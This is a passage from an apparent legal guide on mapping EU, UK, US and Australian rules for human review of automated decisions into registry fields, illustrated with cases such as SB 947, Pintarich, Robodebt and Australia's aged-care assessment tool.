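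None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including benefits and employment. For AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. The postponement did not change the GDPR, so Article 22 still applies to the same systems.

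### Platform work

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than the GDPR for people who find work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes equivalent harm. It has no exception for consent, contractual necessity or brief suspensions, so Uber's argument that its fraud suspensions usually ended quickly would do little to help a platform covered by such a rule.

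Platforms must also have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to oversee their automated systems and override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this work. Without that protection, a reviewer who fears for her job might approve whatever the software recommends. At least every two years, platforms must work with workers' representatives to evaluate how automated decisions affect their workers.

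Under Article 11, a platform that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss them. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, offer compensation.

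EU states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Workers generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the rules bind a platform only where the state has done this. The registry's legal basis field should cite the national law for each country where the platform operates. Where a state has missed the deadline, the platform's workers can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

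### Britain since February 2026

British law contained the same Article 22 until 5 February 2026, when Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced it. The change turned what the ICO described as a prohibition with exceptions into "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. It is not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Offices should therefore keep old versions of registry entries, because an office that faces a complaint about a decision from January 2026 will need the entry as it stood then.

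Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B allows solely automated decisions to use sensitive data only if the organisation has either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or legal authority. Article 22C sets out the safeguards, and Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

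For most other decisions, a British organisation can now let software decide alone if it provides the safeguards. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. According to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the ICO's draft guidance requires information about the particular decision, not just a repeat of the privacy notice. A British benefits office would have to tell the claimant what in her own case led to the suspension, which it could do only if it had kept a record. If the fraud model used health data, as it might for disability benefits, the office would also have to comply with Article 22B.

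Most employers in the ICO's recruitment research believed that their software only supported decisions. An organisation that believes this has to be able to show that a person really made the decision. The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement and says there may be others. The caseworker with sixty flagged claims would probably fail most of them.

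| What the reviewer should do or have | The caseworker in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome | Passes on timing, since she sees the claim before payments stop |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Fails if the screen offers only "approve" |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Fails if she may not depart from the score without her manager's agreement |
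| Have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Fails if all she knows is that a high score means fraud |
| Take into account the data and factors behind the decision | Fails, because she checked only that the file was complete |

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision about a person. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient because they leave some decisions unreviewed. If the benefits office checked one suspension in ten, the other nine would be solely automated. Those nine could still be lawful in Britain with the right safeguards, and the checks might reveal faults in the model, but the office could not tell all ten claimants that a person had decided their cases.

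The draft also excludes the system's designers and staff who only enter data. The designers don't count as reviewers because they finished their work long before anyone made a decision about a particular claimant, so the data team that set the fraud threshold can't provide the human involvement in a suspension. The ICO does accept, as an example of human involvement, a personnel manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in record and then decides whether to issue a warning for lateness.

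The ICO's draft is more permissive about simple rules. If a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept and software applies that choice, the ICO treats the business as having made the decision. By the same reasoning, ending a disability benefit because recorded income exceeds a fixed limit might fall outside Articles 22A to 22D, however serious the consequences. The Dutch draft covers rule-based software as well as machine learning. An organisation that works in both Britain and the EU would be safer keeping a reviewer for such decisions, especially as the ICO may change its draft.

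The ICO's consultation on its guidance on automated decisions closed on 29 May 2026. Lawyers writing for Mondaq expected the final version that summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed it as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which the lawyers expect to take effect in 2027 at the earliest. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account where relevant.

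In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that a "human in the loop" is not enough if that person lacks the information or independence to scrutinise the result (Legal Cheek, *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights*, 2026). It called for stronger safeguards in the UK GDPR and a dedicated AI bill. The ICO had told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). The government made no commitments by its deadline to respond (Privacy International, *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*), so the recommendations have not changed what a British registry must contain.

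### From legal duty to registry field

| Legal duty | Registry field | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: no solely automated decision with significant effects, unless an exception applies | Legal basis, required participants, default outcome | The exception, or a reviewer for every case and no suspension if that reviewer runs out of time |
| GDPR Article 22: human intervention on request, where the organisation relies on contract or consent | Escalation path | The person who hears challenges and can reverse the decision |
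| SCHUFA ruling: a score can be the decision | AI role | Who calculates the score, and how often staff depart from it |
| AI Act Article 14: two people confirm a remote biometric match | Approval rule | "Two of two, checking separately", or the law that lifts the requirement |
| AI Act Article 26: competent overseers | Veto holders | The trained person who can override an output or stop the system |
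| AI Act Articles 12 and 26: logs | Evidence kept | Logs for at least six months, with the names of those who confirmed each biometric match |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10: a human takes decisions to restrict, suspend or dismiss | Decision owner, required participants | The person who answers for these decisions and the staff who may take them |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11: reasons and review | Time allowed, escalation path | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and a reply within two weeks of a request for review |
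| UK GDPR Article 22A: meaningful human involvement, if the organisation says a person decided | Required participants, evidence kept | A reviewer for every case, and a record of what that person examined and could change |
| UK GDPR Article 22B: limits on using sensitive data | Legal basis | The consent, or the contract or legal authority together with the public interest condition |
| UK GDPR Article 22C: safeguards for automated decisions | Consultees, escalation path | How the person affected can comment, and who hears a challenge |
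| UK GDPR Article 22D and the ICO's coming code | Review date | When the owner will next check for new regulations, final guidance and the code |

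## Human reviewers required by American law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies have their own duties, but a private company's duty to involve a person comes mostly from state law, and the states differ on what triggers it. In California, whether employment law applies depends on how heavily the employer relied on a system, while whether the privacy rules apply depends on what the human reviewer did. Colorado's law applies when a system materially influenced the outcome. Several states also restrict who may deny medical treatment as unnecessary. A company operating in several states may therefore need different reviewers at different points for the same kind of decision.

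### California's SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers public and private employers of any size, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The act applies to software whose scores, classifications or recommendations help or replace human judgement, which could include an attendance tracker. It requires human review only for discipline and dismissal. If the benefits office were in California and used productivity scores to discipline its caseworker, the act would protect the caseworker but not the claimant, because the claimant isn't an employee.

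The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses.

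Suppose a delivery company's software flags a driver as unsafe. A manager who fires him without looking at anything else has relied solely on the software. If she watches the footage but would not have acted without the flag, she has probably relied on it primarily. If customers had complained for months and she was already preparing a warning, she may not have relied on it solely or primarily. The law does not define "primarily", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts litigation over the term.

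Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer has the burden of proving either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules on review and notice. A cautious employer would have its registry classify any case that began with a flag as primary reliance, unless the file contains a reason for acting that predates the flag.

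As late as June 2026, the bill required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). The enacted version requires only corroboration and lets the reviewer use the same data as the system. How much that protects an employee depends on which data the reviewer checks. The committee describes delivery vans with AI cameras that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the footage would see the other car, but one who only counted the recorded incidents would repeat the system's mistake. The registry entry should therefore require the reviewer to watch the footage, not just to "check the data".

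If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer may still dismiss the employee on other evidence. The reviewer therefore has a veto over the use of the output but not over the dismissal. The registry entry also needs to name who decides whether the remaining evidence is enough.

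An employer that relied primarily on a system must give the employee a separate written notice along with the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It must also give a contact person but need not name the reviewer. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The law sets no deadline for the answer, so the registry should set one.

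A union and an employer can opt out of the law through a collective agreement that explicitly waives it, sets pay and working conditions, and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. The registry entry should then cite the agreement in its legal basis field.

### California's privacy rules

SB 947 does not require reviewers to be trained. California's rules on automated decision-making technology are stricter about training. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The employment law firm Littler says the rules generally apply to businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data. Covered decisions include those about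 jobs, housing, education, financial services and healthcare.

The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, or "substantially" replaces it because nobody was meaningfully involved. A decision falls outside them only if a human reviewer meets three conditions, which the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, lists in a letter opposing SB 947:

- The reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
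- The reviewer analyses the output together with other information relevant to the decision.
- The reviewer has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A loan officer fails the third condition if she needs her manager's permission to depart from the credit score, even if she understands the score and reads the whole application. The lender must then tell applicants about the technology before using it and, in general, let them opt out.

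A business can offer an appeal to a human instead of the opt-out. The rule on appeals, reposted in myctrl.tools' *7221(b)(1)(A)*, requires a reviewer who understands the output and can change the decision. The reviewer must also consider whatever the applicant submits in support of the appeal. Narrower exceptions, with their own conditions, also cover some hiring and other employment decisions.

As under Article 22, the entry should show whether the business relies on a reviewer before the decision or on an appeal afterwards. The contents list published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2026) shows that the rules also set time limits for answering appeals. The "time allowed" field should include these limits.

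SB 947 can still apply to a dismissal that meets the three conditions. If a well-trained manager with full authority relies primarily on a score, the employer must provide corroboration and give the employee a notice. The privacy agency had considered regulating systems whose output was a "key factor" in a human decision. It narrowed the rules to decisions made without human involvement, although some commenters warned that employers would keep a reviewer in name only. SB 947 now covers some of the decisions the agency left out.

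A third set of California rules, on employment discrimination, requires employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A registry that covers hiring or dismissal in California should give that period in its "evidence kept" field.

### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act in May 2026 with SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026), the law covers technology that a company uses to "materially influence" consequential decisions. Technology can influence a decision without replacing the person who makes it, so a company can't avoid the law just by giving a reviewer more authority.

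Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the company must describe the technology's role to the person in plain language. The person can ask to see certain personal data, correct mistakes, and have a human meaningfully review and reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must tell their customers what human review is appropriate. Developers and their customers must both keep records for at least three years.

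The human review comes after the decision, so the reviewer belongs in the escalation path. Companies must offer review only where it is commercially reasonable, which leaves them some room to refuse. A lender might argue that it can't reconsider thousands of small credit applications by hand, but an employer that dismisses a few people a year would have a much weaker argument. If every refusal needs a written reason and the name of the person who gave it, the lender at least can't start refusing routinely without anyone noticing.

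Colorado cannot fully enforce the law yet. On 27 April 2026 a federal court approved an agreed order in a lawsuit over the earlier act. The order bars the state's attorney general from starting investigations or other enforcement over violations that occur before the court rules on a request for a preliminary injunction or within 14 days after the ruling. The plaintiff has 28 days to make that request once Colorado adopts its final regulations, which the state was still writing in the autumn. The order does not strike down the law, so companies still need a reviewer ready for when the protection ends.

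### Refusals of medical treatment

In health insurance, some states specify the reviewer's profession. Even before insurers began using AI, California allowed only licensed professionals to refuse care on grounds of medical necessity. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's algorithm from denying, delaying or changing care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, can determine medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

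Under this restriction, software can approve a scan on its own, but a refusal requires a physician. That suits a registry well, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken refusal can harm a patient's health. As with suspensions under Article 22, refusal can't be the default outcome, so if the physician runs out of time, the case has to go to another physician.

Other states word the duty differently. Since September 2025, Texas has barred automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". In Arizona, since July 2026, a medical director must personally review a refusal based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. Arizona's wording comes closer to requiring the physician to make the decision, because a physician who simply adopts the software's conclusion would break the rule even after personally signing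 the refusal.

In 2026, California added a related law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. The law covers care but not insurance claims, so a hospital that also runs a health plan would need separate registry entries for treatment and coverage.

State insurance laws also have a large gap. Many employers pay their staff's medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance, and federal law generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Federal regulations require whoever decides an appeal in such a plan to consult a health professional if the refusal involved medical judgement. The professional must have taken no part in the original refusal and has only a consultative role in the appeal.

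### Federal attempts to override the states

An executive order can't repeal a state law, but one issued in December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department joined the Colorado lawsuit in April 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has proposed a policy statement arguing that some state restrictions on AI outputs may conflict with federal law. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and the statement was still a proposal in mid-October. Its argument concerns laws that affect the accuracy of a system's output. A rule requiring a physician to sign a refusal changes only who acts on the output, so the argument seems less of a threat to human review.

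A bill in Congress, the No Robot Bosses Act, would set a stricter federal rule. It would bar employers from relying on automated systems for decisions about work and let people sue for up to $20,000 per violation, or $40,000 if wilful or repeated. The bill is unlikely to advance, according to National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions*.

When Legal 500 reviewed these challenges on 10 November 2026, the deadlines in California and Colorado still stood. A company should put the state duties in its registry now and set an early review date for the Colorado entry.

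### A dismissal and a refused scan

In August 2027 a large California retailer's timecard software flags a shop worker for chronic absence. The store manager wants to dismiss her and has no other complaint, so the company is relying primarily on the flag. A personnel manager has to corroborate it, and finds in the leave records that most of the absences were protected medical leave, much as in an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. The flag is misleading, so the company may not use it, and the dismissal does not go ahead because there are no other grounds.

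If the absences had been unexplained, the personnel manager could have signed to confirm the flag, and the company would have given the worker the notice with the decision. SB 947 requires human corroboration but doesn't specify a job title or even require a signature, so it would let the store manager do the checking. A registry should name someone else, because the store manager wants the dismissal and is poorly placed to find a reason against it.

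SB 947 would not cover a driver who works for the retailer as an independent contractor. The privacy rules could still protect the driver, since they apply to decisions that deny someone contract work.

In the second case, a doctor asks a California insurer to approve a scan of a patient's spine. Software compares the request with the insurer's criteria and recommends refusal. A claims clerk can check that the form is complete but can't sign the refusal. A physician has to read the doctor's reasons and the patient's history, then decide. The clerk could sign a refusal based on a lapsed policy, because that is not a judgement about medical necessity.

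| Decision | Who must act before it takes effect | Who can be asked to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal in California, relying primarily on a flag | A person who corroborates the flag | An appeal reviewer, if the company uses that exception to the privacy rules |
| Dismissal in Colorado, materially influenced by a flag | Nobody under SB 26-189 | A human reviewer, where commercially reasonable |
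| Scan refused as unnecessary by a California insurer | A physician or other competent licensed professional | Whoever hears the insurer's appeals |
| Scan refused as unnecessary by an Arizona insurer | The medical director | Whoever hears the insurer's appeals |
| Scan refused as unnecessary by an employer's self-funded plan | Whoever the plan names | The person deciding the appeal, who must consult a new health professional |

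### Cost, delay and empty signatures

Employers opposed SB 947 mainly because of its cost. CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, estimated that a predecessor bill would cost up to $1 billion. That estimate is a poor guide to the law that passed, because the earlier bill was broader. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, would have covered nearly all employment decisions, protected contractors and required notices before an employer used a system.

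The complaint about overlapping rules is stronger. The Business Software Alliance points out that one dismissal could fall under SB 947, the privacy rules and the discrimination rules, each with its own definitions and standard of human involvement. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, warned of extra documentation and lawsuits against employers who acted in good faith. A single registry entry that meets the strictest standard would reduce the duplication, though someone would still have to work out which standard is strictest. The review should add little delay for an employer that already reads the personnel file before dismissing someone.

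Unions wanted the law because they feared employers would let software decide. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office quoted Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, as saying "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). A coalition including her federation cited a survey by the careers site ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. That would be 12% of all the managers surveyed. The other 48% who used AI this way had some human involvement, but the figures don't show whether those people decided anything or only signed off on the AI's decisions.

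The enacted text does little to address that second fear. It sets no minimum time for a review and allows the reviewer to work for the manager who wants the dismissal. The penalty is $500 per violation, less than a week's full-time pay at California's minimum wage, although courts can add punitive damages and legal fees. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Employees can't sue for lost wages under it, according to *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions*, but they may be able to seek civil penalties on the state's behalf.

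The burden of proof gives employers a better reason to take the review seriously, if somebody brings a case. An employer that has only a signature will struggle to show that anyone corroborated the output. A registry can require the reviewer to write down one fact that supports the dismissal and comes from a source other than the score. For the shop worker, that might be an unexplained absence confirmed by the shift supervisor. Writing it down takes a few minutes, and a reviewer who can't find such a fact has a reason not to sign.

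## Public bodies, lawful authority and duties to consult

A public body has only the powers the law gives it, and the law often gives them to a particular person. Public bodies therefore have less freedom than private employers, who can usually choose which manager confirms a dismissal. If a statute lets "the director" suspend a benefit, a suspension by anyone else is valid only if the director could lawfully delegate the power. For this reason, a public body's registry entry starts with the legal basis field, which should state who holds the power, under which provision, and whether that person may delegate it to an official or a machine.

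### Officials, ministers and the Carltona principle

In 1943 the owner of a British food factory, Carltona Ltd, challenged a wartime requisition order because an official had made it without the responsible minister ever considering it. The Court of Appeal upheld the order, reasoning that ministers have too many powers to use each one personally, so Parliament must expect officials to act for them, and that the minister answers to Parliament for the result. In law, the official's decision is the minister's own rather than a delegated one, as Illingworth stresses in *Medieval institutions*.

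Parliament can still require the minister to act personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's 1970s convictions for trying to escape from internment, because a junior minister had dealt with the detention order when the Secretary of State had to consider it himself.

The Carltona principle doesn't apply to local councils, which need a formal delegation. Cornerstone Barristers' *Delegation of functions* describes a case in which an informal group of councillors and officers in Tower Hamlets took decisions about housing. The judge called this "a grave abuse of power". If the benefits office belonged to an English council, its registry entry would have to cite the delegation that lets a caseworker suspend payments.

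Whether Carltona extends to software is unsettled. The minister arguably answers to Parliament for a department's software just as for its staff. But an official can notice an unusual case and raise it with someone senior, which may be part of why Parliament was content for officials to decide. In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025) says nobody can assume that either a minister's implied power to act through officials or a statutory power to delegate to a person covers an automated system. Sales is a Supreme Court justice, but he said this in a lecture, so no court has to follow it. Butler, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, warns that the rule against delegation is already permissive enough to allow a great deal of delegation.

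The problem is smaller when software only advises. English courts let decision-makers take advice as long as nobody dictates the result to them. Sales suggests that an AI-assisted decision could be lawful if the official met almost the same conditions as a reviewer under Article 22 of the GDPR. Here, though, meeting those conditions protects the validity of the decision. An official who always follows the software's score may also break a separate rule that anyone with discretion must stay open to exceptions.

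### Pintarich: a letter that was not a decision

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official spoke to both men, then entered some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent a letter. The letter offered to accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure", including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid that amount in full by the deadline.

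The official had not read the letter before it went out. He had meant only to agree a date for paying the tax, and he wrongly thought he had no authority to cancel so much interest. The tax office later refused to cancel most of it.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three Federal Court of Australia judges agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so the tax office had made no decision and was still free to decide whether to cancel it. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, according to The Tax Institute (2018).

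Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would upend administrative law if officials could disown what everyone took to be a decision by pointing to what had been in their minds. He also warned that human thought was ceasing to be a usual part of official decisions, and he doubted the majority's expectation that such cases would be rare.

Under the majority's test, if the caseworker clicks "approve" without considering the claim, the claimant's lawyer could argue that nobody decided to suspend it. The office could use the same argument against a claimant who had received a favourable letter. The majority accepted that its test might not suit every legal question. A statute can avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the agency's decision, as Australia's law on registering business names does. Without such a provision, the registry entry should require a named official to read the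 letter before it is sent, and the office should keep a copy with the record of the official's reasons.

### Robodebt

A valid signature doesn't make an unlawful calculation lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. It took a person's income over a period longer than a fortnight and averaged it across the fortnights in that period. Suppose a shop worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she had truthfully reported nothing, and the government would send her a debt notice.

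*Accountability and justice* reports that under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the authorities raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports that the Royal Commission found the scheme caused at least three known suicides. A further A$475 million in compensation, agreed in 2025 subject to court approval, brought the total cost of redress to about A$2.4 billion.

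APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) summarises the Commission's July 2023 finding that the scheme did not follow the income rules in the Social Security Act. The inquiry also produced evidence that senior officials who designed and ran the scheme knew it was unlawful, according to the BBC's *Record payout for victims of 'illegal and immoral' Australian welfare scheme*. A caseworker checking each debt against the averaged figure would have confirmed the arithmetic but missed the legal problem. The choice to use averages at all needed a lawyer's approval. A registry should therefore have an entry for adopting or changing a calculation method, and let a legal officer veto any method that does not follow the statute.

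Australia still has no general law of the kind the Commission wanted. The government consulted on one between November 2024 and January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and in 2026 it told the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill in September 2026 to require human oversight and an override for high-risk decisions. The government was unlikely to support it, according to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

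Transparency has improved little. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

Governments also differ on whether to automate decisions that involve discretion. New Zealand passed a law in May 2026 to automate more welfare decisions, but only straightforward ones that "do not require discretion", according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). An Australian bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion or forming a state of mind. UTS (2026) objects that questions about a person's support needs have no single right answer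 and require human judgement. A statute like the Australian bill would settle whether the agency may use a machine, but the agency would still need to name who is accountable for the machine's judgements.

### A delegate who cannot change the result

In Australia's aged-care system, officials have the legal power to decide how much home support each older person gets, but an algorithm determines the result. Since November 2025, assessors have visited older people and entered their findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool. Officials called assessment delegates then make the decision. The law requires them to follow methods set out in the rules, and an algorithm applies those methods.

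The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) include the instructions sent to staff just before the launch. Staff could override the tool's result to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care, but not to move someone between levels of continuing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the delegates had formal authority, while whoever set the rules and the algorithm had real authority.

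The department's reason was consistency. Two people with the same needs should get the same support, and funding is limited. This is a serious argument because assessors could differ in how generous they are. But a department can also control inconsistency by asking for written reasons and comparing override rates, while still letting someone correct a bad result.

The evidence for removing the human decision-maker was thin. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments and mainly judged whether the data could support a system running alongside human funding decisions. It did not review whether the system could work without a human decision-maker. Taylor Fry also advised running such systems for a period without letting them affect funding.

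By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. People with surprising results are more likely to ask for a review, so the algorithm's overall error rate may be much lower.

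The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had run the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his conclusion that the department had not understood important parts of its own legal rules and might still not understand them.

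The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. Kate Chaney MP says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that the government's fix covers only cases that are "clearly incorrect". A Senate committee has since called for clinicians to be able to override the algorithm at the point of assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

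An accurate registry entry would have listed the delegate as the holder of the statutory power and a second person as the owner of the algorithm's rules. It would not have listed the delegate as a reviewer, because a reviewer can change the outcome. Anyone reading the entry could have seen that no one who met the older person could change the level of support.

### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

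Memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), governs how American federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can count as high-impact even when a person makes the final decision. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it would not bind a county benefits office.

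An agency using high-impact AI must follow seven minimum practices. Before use, it tests the system and completes an impact assessment. It then monitors the system, trains the people who operate it, and provides human oversight suited to the risk. Where appropriate, it also offers affected people a timely human review and an appeal, and seeks feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices, and must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply unless they have a waiver.

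The agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system, in coordination with other relevant officials. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency must report waivers to OMB and publish a summary, and the officer must reassess them every year. Limited pilot projects can also be exempt from the minimum practices, so a registry should record when a pilot ends and who may extend it.

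The waiver rule has a weakness because the memorandum makes the same chief AI officer who grants waivers responsible for promoting AI use. An officer under pressure to launch a system can excuse it from a safeguard, and the other officials have no stated veto. An agency could treat each waiver as a separate decision in its registry and require a second approval from its civil rights or privacy office. OMB can replace its memoranda quickly, so the entry should cite the version the agency followed and set an early review date.

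### Three approvals for an autonomous weapon

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 names the posts that must approve weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input once activated. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs senior approval twice.

| Stage | Officials who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
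| Before fielding | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

In registry terms, the approval rule is "three of three" at each stage, so every official holds a veto. The acquisition chief takes over the technical seat from the research chief at the second stage, when the question changes from whether the weapon can work to whether it is ready to buy and use. The second approval matters because testing may have revealed faults since the first.

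The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, for urgent military need. The directive also exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to each one.

None of these officials approves an individual strike. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and how it is used. A registry therefore needs separate entries for approving a weapon and for using it. The same applies at the lower impact levels of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, where a senior official approves the system and software may then decide each case.

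### From information to consent

Approvers sit inside the organisation, but many laws also give a role to people outside the chain of command, such as workers, claimants and the public. The weakest duty is to inform them. Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires an employer to inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work. The article gives workers no right to reply, so they hold no decision right under it. The notice is still required, so the registry entry should block the system from going live until someone has recorded sending it.

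Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. This duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most kinds of high-risk AI, and to companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, who may be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also sets out who will oversee the system and how people can complain if something goes wrong. The organisation must send the results to the national authority that supervises AI products, but need not wait for its approval. The Act's recitals encourage but do not require organisations to involve affected groups. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the start of both articles has been postponed to December 2027.

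Consultation gives people a right to influence the decision-maker before the decision. English courts apply four conditions, known as the Gunning principles after a 1985 case about school closures. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the replies. A benefits office that consults after signing a five-year contract for a fraud-detection model would struggle to meet the first condition.

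The strongest duty is to obtain consent. Under section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, must agree before the employer introduces technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a company where staff used private accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts, so it couldn't monitor them.

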